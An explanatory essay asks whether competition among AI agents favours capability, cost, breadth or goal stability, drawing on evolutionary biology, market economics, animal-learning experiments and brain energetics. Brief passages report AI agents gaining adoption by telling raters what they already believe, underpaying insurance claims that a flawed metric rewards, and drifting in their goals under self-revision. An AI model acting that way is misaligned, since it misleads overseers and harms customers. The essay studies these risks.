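# Does competition among AI agents reward capability, or something else?

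## What does it mean to say that AI agents are under competitive selection?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks, such as negotiating a price or writing code, with little step-by-step direction. Agents compete, directly or through the companies that run them, for customers, contracts, computing power and permission to operate. Companies copy some designs and drop others. When a design spreads because of its traits rather than luck, this is a form of selection, the process biologists use to explain how species change.

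Suppose an insurance company runs two AI agents on the same stream of claims. They use the same underlying model but different system prompts, the written instructions a model receives before it starts a task. After a month, agent A has closed its claims at a lower cost than agent B without drawing more complaints. The company switches B off, sets up ten copies of A in its other offices and lets an engineer adjust the wording of each copy's prompt. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) modelled their experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* on this routine, in which firms try different set-ups, discontinue the poor ones and copy the good ones.

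### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population must differ (variation), different variants must survive and reproduce at different rates in their environment (differential propagation), and parents that contribute more to future generations must tend to have offspring that do the same (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

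The insurance company met the first two conditions within a month, since the agents' prompts differed and the company made ten copies of A and stopped using B. Heredity is harder to establish, because copies of A may not perform as well as A did. If A did well only because it happened to get simple claims that month, its copies will do no better than B's would have, and repeating the process will not improve the agents' performance.

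Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open, so the argument applies without genes. It also applies without scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster than the other. Competition adds a limiting resource, the one that runs out first and so caps growth. For the two insurance agents, that resource was the supply of claims, because any claim that went to A was unavailable to B.

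Several things can pass from one AI agent to the next. Model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, pass on unchanged when someone copies the file, and with changes when a developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further, usually on narrower examples) or distils it (trains a new model to imitate its answers). System prompts pass on as text, which an engineer can edit in minutes. The tool set-up, meaning the databases, browsers and payment systems that an agent can use, can pass on with the prompt. Company practices, such as which tasks staff give to an agent and who checks the results, spread when one firm imitates another. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add stored memories to the list. Imitation counts as heredity here because the standard equation for evolutionary change requires only that each generation resemble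 the last, whether or not anything literally reproduces, as Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.

Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators from interactors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes a replicator as something that passes on its structure in copies, and an interactor as something that interacts as a whole with its environment. Weights and prompts are replicators, and the running agent is an interactor. The insurance company judged a running agent but copied a prompt.

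AI agents can also pass on what they learn while working, for example when an agent's copies start with its accumulated notes. Animals cannot do this through their genes. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, call this Lamarckian evolution, after the older theory that offspring inherit acquired traits. They show that it adapts a population faster than selection among fixed variants when the learning is effective enough.

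The best evidence that real models have heredity and variation comes from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among the site's 1.86 million models. One base model from IBM, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Five of its eighteen direct offspring were fine-tuned versions and the rest were compressed ones, and only two of the eighteen had offspring of their own. Models in the same family resembled each other more than randomly chosen models did, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, since siblings are two steps apart and a child is one step from its parent. Developers probably tend to alter a given parent in the same direction.

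Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance between models mainly from their descriptive labels and documentation, so they learned more about licences and languages than about behaviour. They found that models drifted towards permissive licences, English-only support and shorter documentation, none of which is a gain in ability.

Training a single model differs from competitive selection, although it too improves performance by trial and correction. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) compares a training run to the development of one organism. Selection begins when developers and users decide which finished models to keep, modify, distil into successors or abandon. The evolutionary mathematics that Dalla Riva applies to these lineages fits small laboratory populations better than commercial markets. It no longer applies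 if a model's success depends heavily on which rivals are present, if the conditions of use change quickly, or if engineers change the objective.

### Levels and selectors

Selection can act on a prompt, a whole agent, a model or the company that develops it. At each level, the selector is whoever or whatever determines which variants multiply.

| Level | What varies | How it spreads | Selectors |
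|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Wording of the instructions | Engineers or optimising programs reuse and edit the text | Engineers, automatic tests |
| Agent | Prompt, tools, memory and model in combination | Firms run more copies of the same set-up | The firm that runs the agent, its customers |
| Model | Weights | Buyers adopt it; developers fine-tune or distil it | Buyers, developers, benchmark scores |
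| Developer | Research methods, prices, release practices | The company grows; rivals imitate it | Investors, customers, regulators |

Users can select among AI agents without intending to. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who run AI assistants under minimal supervision. Each user compares results with a randomly chosen peer and may adopt that peer's model and general instructions. The larger the gap in their payoffs, the more likely the user is to switch. Some combinations of model and instructions spread through the population and others disappear, even though no user ranks all the assistants.

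Selection can favour a trait at one level and act against it at another. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal inherited particle displaces the normal one inside the cell. Fungi that end up with only the abnormal particle die. Selection among particles favours the abnormal particle, but selection among fungi favours the normal one, and the mixture persists.

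*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) reports a similar conflict among five commercial language models. In the game, six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool ends below the target of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining savings with a known probability. If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 and keeps 20.

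Now suppose five players pay 20 units each and the sixth pays 18, with the risk set at 90%. The pool falls 2 units short. On average, the five keep 2 units each and the sixth keeps 2.2. The sixth player caused the shortfall but still does better than the others, so a rule that copies the highest earner will copy that player.

Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to calculate which model would spread under such a rule. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which typically contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. At 90% risk, 47% of games reached the target under this selection, compared with 76% when models entered the group at random. In a population of 30 agents with randomly mixed groups, selection at moderate and high risk instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed an equal share.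 A population of only seven or eight agents was enough to produce this change. These results are calculated from measured play, since no agents actually copied one another, and the winners changed when selection was weak or when a candidate model was removed. Still, a firm that promoted its agents by comparing them only with their immediate teammates could end up with more of the agents that make its teams fail.

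### Capability, cost, breadth and goal stability

In everyday use, "better" covers several traits of an agent that selection can change separately. Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do, regardless of what it costs to run. Cost is what the owner spends to finish a task. For language models, much of this cost depends on the number of tokens used. Tokens are the units of text that models read and write, each about three quarters of a word, and developers set prices per token.

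Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do, regardless of their difficulty. It needs its own name because a system can do a difficult task without being able to do many others. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but, as Hendrycks notes, could play no other game. That limitation wouldn't matter to a company that needed only chess.

Goal stability is the tendency of an agent and its copies to keep pursuing the same goals over time and under pressure. Its opposite is goal drift. A highly capable agent can still drift. Rana and Singh cite a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. These revisions may improve the agent's work, but they also give its goals more chances to change.

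Selection on one trait may also change another, and biologists call such traits correlated. Accuracy and token use were correlated in the simulated arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, where charging for tokens also lowered accuracy.

### Why the fittest need not be the best

A variant's fitness is how fast its share of the population grows in a given environment. The fittest variant is the one copied most in that environment, so a variant that is fittest in one market may disappear in another. Quality affects fitness only by affecting how much a variant is copied.

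Lo and Zhao use a model that makes the difference easy to calculate. Each member of a lineage chooses action *a* with probability *f* and action *b* otherwise. The environment then takes one of two states, the same for all members. In the first state, which occurs with probability *p*, those who chose *a* leave *m* offspring each and the others leave none. In the second state the outcomes are reversed. The long-run growth rate of the lineage is

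log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* equals *p*. Take *p* = 0.7 and *m* = 2. A lineage that chooses *a* 90% of the time makes the right choice in 66% of cases on average. A lineage that chooses *a* 70% of the time is right in only 58%. Yet the formula gives the first a typical decline of about 7% per generation and the second a typical growth of almost 9%. The first lineage does better in most generations, but each bad one cuts it to a fifth of its size. A lineage that always chose *a* would be right most often of all, at 70%, and would die out the first time the environment turned. Copies of one AI agent are in a comparable position when a change in the law or a newly discovered security flaw affects all of them at once.

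Fitness can also differ from quality because of what the selector measures. The insurance company measured cost and complaints. If customers rarely notice that they received too little, an agent that underpays claims will score well and multiply. Lo and Zhao prove a general version of this for agents that search for their own improvements. They show that when the evaluation target is wrong, trying more variants leads the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps rising.

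### Breeders and ecosystems

In breeder selection, people set the criteria and control which AI systems multiply. In ecosystem selection, the pressures arise from an open environment and no one controls the copying. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew this distinction in a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", whose abstract appears in The Living Library. The philosopher Maarten Boudry adopts the distinction in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), but disagrees with them and with Hendrycks about how near the dangerous form is.

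The insurance company acted as a breeder. A market contains many breeders, and it may move in a direction that none of them chose, even though a person approved every copy. Breeders can also misjudge what they are breeding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures.

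Under either kind of selection, four outcomes are plausible. The most capable agents may spread because they can do work that their rivals cannot. If several agents are good enough for the job, the cheapest may have the advantage. The most specialized may do best where a buyer needs only one task done well. Goal stability could matter most where owners run thousands of copies for long periods and cannot check each one.

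Selectors may also respond to something other than these four traits. Hendrycks observes that merely appearing useful can get an AI system adopted, and that when human raters know less than the system does, training can reward it for telling them what they already believe. An agent that does this could take customers from a rival that is more capable, cheaper, better specialised and steadier in its goals.

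## When does extra thinking earn back its cost?

A more capable agent usually costs more to run, because it uses a larger model or generates more tokens before it acts. Whether the extra spending pays depends on a short sum:

profit per task = (chance of success × value of the task) − running cost.

Suppose a strong agent succeeds 95% of the time and costs $1.00 a task, while a cheap one succeeds 85% of the time and costs $0.10. The strong agent brings in an extra 10% of the task's value on average for an extra $0.90, so it earns more only when a task is worth over $9. It earns $18.00 on a $20 task, compared with $16.90 for the cheap agent, but only $3.75 on a $5 task, compared with $4.15.

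The value in this sum is the fee the owner receives for a success, and competition can lower that fee. If rivals bid the fee for a $20 job down to $5, the cheap agent becomes more profitable, even though a success is still worth $20 to the customer. Customers have a reason to pay more for the strong agent's work only if they can see that it is more reliable.

A failure can also cost more than the lost fee. If fixing a failure costs *L*, the strong agent earns more whenever the task's value plus *L* exceeds $9. An owner who charges $2 to process an invoice therefore earns more with the strong agent if a wrong invoice costs more than $7 to fix.

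### The resource that runs out first

So far the owner could run either agent on every available task. Now suppose the owner can spend only $100 a day on computing and has more $20 tasks than that will cover. The strong agent handles 100 tasks and earns $18 per dollar of computing. The cheap agent handles 1,000 and earns $169 per dollar. Its lower success rate hardly matters, because each failure uses only ten cents of computing.

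Staff time could be the limit instead. Suppose employees must deal with every failure and can clear 15 a day. They could then support 100 tasks a day from the cheap agent, which fails at 15% of them, or 300 from the strong agent, which fails at 5%.

| What runs out first | Strong agent's daily profit | Cheap agent's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Customers (100 tasks a day) | $1,800 | $1,690 |
| Computing power ($100 a day) | $1,800 | $16,900 |
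| Staff time (15 failures a day) | $5,400 | $1,690 |

The owner can also use both agents. With $100 of computing and 500 tasks, the owner can run the cheap agent on every task for $50 and spend the other $50 on upgrading 55 tasks to the strong agent, at $0.90 each. If the tasks differ in value, the most valuable ones should get the upgrade.

The limiting resource can also change as a market grows. While demand exceeds the available computing power, owners who reinvest their profits will expand faster with the cheap agent. Once every customer has an agent, each extra task has to come from a rival, and profit per task matters more than profit per dollar. The strong agent could then gain market share on tasks worth more than $9, unless competition has pushed fees below that level.

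### Retries, long tasks and contests

A cheap agent can often try again. If the owner can detect failures for free, and a second attempt has the same 85% chance of success as the first, one retry raises the cheap agent's success rate to 97.75%. Only 15% of tasks need the retry, so the expected cost is $0.115. This is both cheaper and more reliable than a single attempt by the strong agent, so the cheap agent is the better choice whatever the task is worth. If the strong agent also gets a retry, it reaches 99.75% at an expected cost of $1.05, but the added reliability justifies the added cost only if the task is worth more than about $47.

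An owner with access to both agents can earn even more on $20 tasks by giving the strong agent only the tasks the cheap one fails. This approach succeeds 99.25% of the time, costs $0.25 per task and makes a profit of $19.60, compared with $19.44 for two cheap attempts and $18.90 for two strong ones.

All of this assumes that failures are independent and easy to detect. An agent that misunderstands a type of contract will probably misunderstand it again. If second attempts succeed on fewer than two-thirds of the failures, the cheap agent stays below the strong agent's 95% success rate. Checking may also cost money. If a person has to check every first attempt on a $20 task, the cheap agent with a retry beats an unchecked strong agent only if each check costs less than about $1.44.

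Code is easy to check because a computer can run it. Borthwick (2026), in *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, used an automated process to develop agents for a set of data-science coding problems. One agent solved 87.3% of the problems at 5.4 cents each, and another solved 73.7% at 0.2 cents. At those prices, the more expensive agent earns more after costs if a correct answer is worth over 38 cents. This 5.4-cent agent has three models from different companies write solutions, runs all three, and accepts the majority result. It pays for further model responses only when the three disagree. Agreement is an imperfect test, since models can share a mistake. Spending more also did not guarantee a better score, as another of Borthwick's agents cost 12.7 cents a problem and solved 86.2%.

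Long tasks favour reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a five-step task about 95% of the time, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time completes it about 86% of the time. These completion rates are close to those of the strong and cheap agents. If a task has 50 steps and any error ruins it, the same two agents succeed about 61% and 22% of the time. If the longer task also costs ten times as much to run, $10 with the strong agent and $1 with the cheap one, the task value above which the strong agent earns more rises only from about $9 to about $23.

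The strong agent's lead in success rate is widest at about 54 steps, and at 200 steps it succeeds only 13% of the time. Checks along the way also shrink the lead. If the cheap agent can detect each wrong step and retry it once, with the retry's outcome independent of the first attempt, it completes the 50-step task about 96% of the time.

In a winner-takes-all contest, a small edge in quality can bring a large reward. Suppose a customer orders the same $20 job from both agents and pays only for the better result. If the strong agent's work is slightly better whenever both succeed, the cheap agent wins only when the strong agent fails, about 4% of the time. The cheap agent's expected profit falls from $16.90 to $0.75, while the strong agent still makes $18.

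Contests can also push owners into spending that leaves them all worse off. If two owners both enter cheap agents and win equally often, each makes about $9.68. Either could raise its profit to $18 by switching to a strong agent, which would leave the other with $0.75 unless it switched too. Once both have switched, each makes about $8.98. The customer gains a little, since the chance that at least one agent succeeds rises from 97.75% to 99.75%. The strong agent's large advantage over a cheap one depends on the customer being able to tell good work from slightly better work. If the customer picks at random between two successful results, that advantage drops to $1.10.

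### When learning beats a fixed habit

Biologists have studied a similar trade-off in animals. An animal can inherit a fixed preference, such as laying eggs on one kind of fruit, or it can learn from experience which fruit is best. Learning is useful only if the environment stays the same long enough for the animal to apply what it learned, so the common explanation that learning evolves because environments change was incomplete.

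The biologist David Stephens resolved this in *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning* (1991) by separating change between generations from change within a lifetime. Learning has the greatest advantage when parents' conditions are a poor guide to their offspring's, but an individual's early experience is a good guide to the rest of its life. If conditions stay the same for many generations, an inherited habit works without the effort of learning. If they change from day to day, neither habit nor experience helps.

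Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, divided the problem into how often the same action is best, which they call fixity, and how reliably experience points to the best action. In the simplest case, an animal has two options. Option A is best with probability *p*, which is at least one half, and experience points to the right option with probability *q*. An animal that always chooses A is right with probability *p*, and one that always follows its experience is right with probability *q*, so learning is better when *q* is greater than *p*.

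Suppose A is best 90% of the time and experience is 80% reliable. Experience can point to B because B is best and the signal is correct, with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or because A is best and the signal is wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. When experience points to B, then, B is the right choice only 31% of the time, so even an animal that understood the odds perfectly would ignore what it had learned. If learning also uses resources worth *c*, and the right choice is worth *V*, learning is worthwhile only when (*q* − *p*) × *V* exceeds *c*. The same condition separated the two AI agents, with *q* = 95% and *p* = 85%.

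An insurer could run into the same problem. If 90% of its claims are valid, an agent that approves everything is right 90% of the time. A more sophisticated agent that studies the documents and is right 85% of the time would do worse, unless paying a false claim costs much more than refusing a valid one.

Fruit flies are convenient for testing the theory because a generation can take as little as two weeks. In the experiments described in Iturralde (2018), *Transcriptomics of learning*, flies first encounter orange and pineapple food, one of which contains bitter quinine, and later choose where to lay their eggs. The researchers raise the next generation from the eggs laid on one flavour. They set fixity by changing how often each flavour leads to surviving offspring, and reliability by changing how often the quinine correctly marks the flavour to avoid.

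The results supported the theory. Dunlap's doctoral dissertation, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), reports that over 30 generations, fixity and reliability together determined whether flies evolved to learn or not to learn. Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens (2015) point out in *Experimental Evolution and Economics* that learning can therefore reduce an animal's reproductive success, and that flies bred to learn better in an earlier experiment also competed less successfully for survival.

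That earlier experiment, by Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki, used conditions close to ideal for learning. The good flavour alternated between generations, so a fixed preference was right only half the time, while the quinine reliably showed which flavour to avoid. Kawecki reports in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that the original flies showed no detectable learning in the test, but within two dozen generations every selected population learned well. These flies also became better at avoiding a smell paired with violent shaking, though they had not been selected for this.

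Improvements in learning can also be narrower. In a second experiment, Dunlap-Lehtilä varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable smells learned better about smells than colours, and flies from environments with reliable colours did the reverse. This may be because selection produces a general improvement when only one kind of lesson is available, and a more specialized one when some lessons are worth more than others. In all these experiments the flies chose between two foods, whereas an AI agent may face a much wider range of decisions.

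### Reasoning about other players

The best flavour did not depend on what other flies had learned. In a market, though, much of an agent's environment is other agents that are also adapting. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* criticises an influential early model of learning by the biologist Calvin Harley for reducing a contest among learners to learning about a fixed, averaged environment.

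In economists' level-*k* model of strategic reasoning, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best response to level 1, and so on. In laboratory games, most people appear to reason only one or two levels deep. Mohlin (2012), in *Evolution of theories of mind*, studied how evolution would act on a population of players with different levels and found that, under plausible conditions, lower levels survive alongside higher ones.

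Suppose two agents want the same contract, and each can insist or yield. If only one insists, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. If both yield, they split the contract and get 3 each. If both insist, they end up in a dispute and lose 2 each. A level 1 agent assumes its opponent chooses at random, so it insists, which earns 2 on average compared with 1.5 for yielding. A level 2 agent expects a level 1 opponent to insist, so it yields. A level 3 agent expects a level 2 opponent to yield, so it insists.

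Yielding earns more than insisting when most agents insist, and less when most yield. The population settles at 60% insisting and 40% yielding, where both choices earn 1.2, as does choosing by coin toss. A level-3 agent then acts the same as a level-1 agent and earns the same, so any cost of the additional reasoning puts it at a disadvantage.

The economist Dale Stahl (1993) had reached a similar conclusion in *Evolution of Smart_n Players*. In Stahl's model, some players anticipate less sophisticated ones, while others follow a fixed strategy. A player whose fixed strategy happens to be right earns as much as one who worked it out. Selection acts on what players do, so it cannot remove the lucky player, and it favours that player if reasoning reduces a player's payoff.

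Deep reasoning can fail to spread even when it uses no extra resources. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated players who try to infer how their opponents think. In competitive games, highly sophisticated players could not fully exploit simpler ones because of what the researchers call an "informational cost". In cooperative games, selection favoured lower levels of sophistication.

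In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (2014; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2016), Robalino and Robson reached the opposite conclusion by changing the game over time. Players take turns, and each sequence of moves leads to an outcome, such as a division of goods. New outcomes keep entering the game. Players know their own preferences but not each other's. Naive players learn from experience but treat each new combination of outcomes as a separate problem. Sophisticated players infer others' preferences from their choices and apply that knowledge to new combinations.

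Learning the other player's preferences helps because there are far fewer pairs of outcomes than possible games. A game with two players and two moves each has four final positions. With 100 possible outcomes, there are 100 million ways to fill those positions but only 4,950 pairs of outcomes. After 100,000 games, a sophisticated player has seen the second player choose between each pair about 20 times on average, while a naive player has seen at most one in a thousand of the possible games.

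The advantage of sophistication depends on how fast new outcomes arrive. *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (2012), a precursor of the model, explains why it disappears at both extremes. If new outcomes are rare enough, naive players eventually meet almost every game and play it correctly. If they arrive too often, neither type of player knows enough for sophistication to help. With *n* outcomes there are roughly *n*² pairs and *n*⁴ four-outcome games, so sophistication helps when the number of games played so far grows faster than *n*² but more slowly than *n*⁴.

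Robalino and Robson prove that, at these intermediate rates, one sophisticated strategy takes over the population, even if sophistication carries a small penalty in every game. Its players learn the others' preferences and choose their best move, assuming that everyone who moves later will also choose their best move. Naive players lose even if they play perfectly from the second time they meet a situation, because almost every situation they meet is new.

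Robalino and Robson differ from Stahl and Mohlin mostly because they make different assumptions about novelty. If the game stays the same, a player with a lucky habit can do as well as one who reasons well, indefinitely. In Robalino and Robson's model, the games change while the players' preferences stay the same. Flies evolved to learn under similar conditions, when old habits were unreliable but recent experience was a good guide. The model's naive players are also unusually limited, since they cannot carry anything over from one game to a similar one. The result is therefore stronger evidence that it helps to generalise at all than that it helps to reason at level 5 instead of level 2.

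Robalino and Robson also assume that each role has so many players that no individual can gain by disguising its preferences. With only a few players, a supplier might refuse a deal it would like in order to appear tougher in the next negotiation. An agent that inferred the supplier's preferences from that refusal would get them wrong.

### Do markets reward accurate beliefs?

Economists have long debated whether competition can replace reasoning. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Armen Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer can predict that the travellers who keep going will be on that road, although none of them planned it. Similarly, firms that make a profit survive in a market, whether through foresight, imitation or luck.

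Milton Friedman (1953) went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, arguing that firms that act as profit maximisers, for whatever reason, will prosper and gain resources, while other firms will lose them. He concluded that economists can treat the survivors as if they had calculated the best decision. The market selection hypothesis, which grew out of such arguments, holds that markets shift wealth towards those who make the most accurate decisions. Alchian's argument supports only the weaker claim that surviving firms need only make a profit against the rivals they actually have, and that a lucky firm's gains last only if it keeps the habit that made it successful.

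Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out conditions under which the hypothesis holds for investors. Suppose an event occurs in 60% of rounds. One trader knows this, and another believes the figure is 70%. Each divides its whole wealth between bets for and against the event in proportion to its beliefs, at the same market prices. Whenever the event occurs, the accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's falls by a factor of 0.6/0.7. Whenever it does not, the ratio rises by a factor of 0.4/0.3. The average growth in the logarithm of the ratio is

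0.6 × log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.0226.

This quantity, the relative entropy, measures how far the second trader's beliefs are from the truth. The accurate trader gains about 2.3% a round on its rival and typically doubles its relative wealth in 31 rounds. Yet it falls back relative to its rival in six rounds out of ten, and after 30 rounds it is still behind more than a quarter of the time. An owner who compared two trading agents after a short trial could easily keep the less accurate one.

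In the same calculation, an accurate trader that spends 3% of its wealth each round on research or computing to get its better forecast falls behind a less accurate trader that spends nothing on forecasting. A more patient trader, which consumes less and reinvests more, can also make up for somewhat worse beliefs.

*If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves that in complete markets, where people can trade on every possible event, traders with less accurate beliefs eventually lose their share of wealth, whatever their attitudes to risk. The proof assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits and that all traders are equally patient. In incomplete markets the result can fail. For example, a trader who overestimates the return on an investment may therefore save more and end up richer than one who judges it correctly.

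J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann (1991) showed in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* how irrational investors can survive, and even come to own most of the wealth, by taking more risk. Suppose a safe asset returns 2% a year, and a risky one returns 8% on average with a standard deviation of 20%. A cautious investor who judges the risks correctly puts 30% of its wealth in the risky asset, and its wealth grows by about 3.6% a year over the long run. An overconfident investor who underestimates the risk puts in 70%, and its wealth grows by about 5.2%. The cautious investor's share of total wealth therefore shrinks, even though it has made no mistake given its preference for less risk. Beyond a certain point, though, taking more risk slows growth. If an investor borrows to hold three times its wealth in the risky asset, its wealth grows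 no faster than the safe 2%, and borrowing more makes it grow even more slowly.

De Long and colleagues assumed in this model that irrational traders do not affect prices. Blume and Easley let prices respond, so as overconfident investors become richer, they bid up the risky asset and reduce its future returns. In an earlier paper, *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990), De Long and colleagues also let irrational traders move prices, but gave the rational investors short horizons. Unpredictable swings in the irrational traders' opinions then made the asset riskier for anyone who might have to sell soon. Rational investors therefore held back from correcting the price, and the irrational traders could earn higher average returns for bearing a risk they had created.

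## What does a large brain cost the animal that has one?

In the trade-offs so far, the cost of thinking was a single number, such as $1.00 a task or *c* per decision. Biologists have measured what makes up that cost in animals. An animal has to feed its brain constantly and grow it before it is of much use.

### Feeding a brain

The brain makes up roughly 2–3% of body mass in mice, monkeys and humans. It accounts for about 8% of basal metabolic rate (the energy the body uses at rest) in mice, over 10% in primates and about 20% in humans, according to Goncerzewicz, Bonda-Ostaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives lower figures for most mammals (3–4%) and for monkeys and apes (about 8%), but 20–25% for humans. Brain tissue needs about 22 times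 as much energy as the same amount of muscle, according to Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*.

An animal can save energy in a famine by growing less or putting off reproduction, but it cannot reduce the energy supply to its brain. Interrupting that supply generally does lasting damage to brain development and cognition, as van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) explain in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*. Suppose an adult human uses 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest, 300 of them in the brain. If a food shortage leaves only 1,000, the brain still takes 300, and the rest of the body gets 700 instead of 1,200. A species therefore needs enough food for its brain even in the worst season, however good the yearly average is.

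### Growing a brain

Kuzawa and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used brain scans to calculate the human brain's glucose use from birth to adulthood. The brain's glucose use peaks in childhood, when it equals 66% of the body's resting metabolism and 43% of the child's total daily energy needs, which also include movement and growth.

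Kuzawa's team found that the brain's energy burden on the body peaks at the age of four or five, PsyPost reported. Researchers had expected it to peak at birth, when the brain is largest relative to the body. Older estimates had put the brain's share of resting metabolism at about 87% in newborns and 44% in five-year-olds.

Children's bodies grow most slowly at the ages when their brains use the most glucose. William Leonard, one of Kuzawa's co-authors, concluded in Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014) that humans evolved to grow slowly to free fuel for the brain. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it, since growth and brain development could both follow a schedule that evolved for another reason.

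A young animal also faces what van Schaik and colleagues call a bootstrapping problem. Its brain uses a lot of energy while it grows, but works poorly until it has finished growing and the animal has had time to practise. If the young animal had to find all its own food, it would run short of energy long before its brain could help it find more. In mammals and many birds, parents provide the food that the young can't find themselves.

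Bird species that hatch helpless and are fed by their parents end up with larger brains for their body size than species such as ducks, which hatch with well-developed brains and soon feed themselves. This is because the parents of helpless chicks supply the energy for almost all of the brain's growth. Most fish get nothing from their parents beyond the contents of the egg, and their brain growth slows soon after they hatch. Cold-blooded vertebrates as a group have brains about a tenth the size of those of birds and mammals of similar body size. Differences in parental care may explain only part of that gap, since warm-blooded animals also take in far more energy.

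### What gives way to the brain?

An animal's energy budget has to balance:

energy from food = brain + gut + other organs + growth + reproduction + movement.

If the brain uses a larger share of an animal's energy, the animal must either eat more or use less energy for something else. In 1995, the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive tissue hypothesis, which holds that a smaller gut offset the energy needs of a larger brain in human evolution. Humans have brains three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet the two species use about the same amount of energy at rest per kilogram of body mass. Humans also have much smaller guts, and gut tissue uses a lot of energy. A better diet, perhaps with more meat, could have allowed humans to manage with a smaller gut.

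*Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) compared 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, and found no correlation between brain size and gut size, so mammals with large brains for their size do not tend to have small guts. Mammals instead typically trade brain size against fat reserves, as Potts noted in *Big brains explained* (2011). Fat and brains may be alternative ways to survive a shortage, since fat stores energy and a better brain can help an animal find scarce food. The lack of a correlation with gut size does not rule out a brain-gut trade-off in human ancestors, but it removes the main reason to expect one.

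Under Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik's expensive brain hypothesis, a species can fuel a larger brain by taking in more energy overall or by using less for digestion, growth, reproduction or movement. Human ancestors may have used several of these methods over two million years, including slower growth and walking on two legs, which uses less energy than climbing or knuckle-walking, according to National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains*. Comparisons across species offer some support for the hypothesis, since mammals with larger brains tend to have higher metabolic rates and take longer to reach adulthood.

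The broader hypothesis is also harder to test, because it allows a large brain to be paired with savings anywhere, so failing to find a saving in one organ does not count against it. It may also help explain why brain sizes differ. Isler and van Schaik argue in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* that if intelligence is useful to primates almost everywhere, most of the variation in their brain size may come from differences in how well each species can avoid the drawbacks of a large brain. A small-brained species might benefit from more intelligence but be unable to support a larger brain.

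### Guppies bred for larger brains

Species differ in diet, lifespan, habitat and much else, so any of these could explain a correlation between brain size and another trait. In a breeding experiment, researchers change one trait, keep every breeding line under the same conditions and see what else changes.

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, defend the results of one such experiment on guppies, small tropical fish. Weighing a fish's brain requires killing the fish, so the team let each pair breed before dissecting the parents and calculating their brain size relative to body length. They bred the next large-brained generation from the offspring of the pairs with the largest relative brain sizes, and the next small-brained generation from the offspring of the pairs with the smallest. They ran three separate lines in each direction, which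 made it less likely that chance would produce the same difference in all of them.

After two generations, the large-brained fish had brains 9% larger than those of the small-brained fish, with no difference in body size. By the fifth generation the gap was 15.4%, and the larger brains contained 11.9% more neurons.

To test learning, the researchers showed each female two cards, one with two symbols and the other with four, and always put food beside the same number. They then took the food away and recorded which card the fish swam to first. They changed the sizes of the symbols between training and test so that a fish could not succeed by remembering size alone. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones, but males showed no difference.

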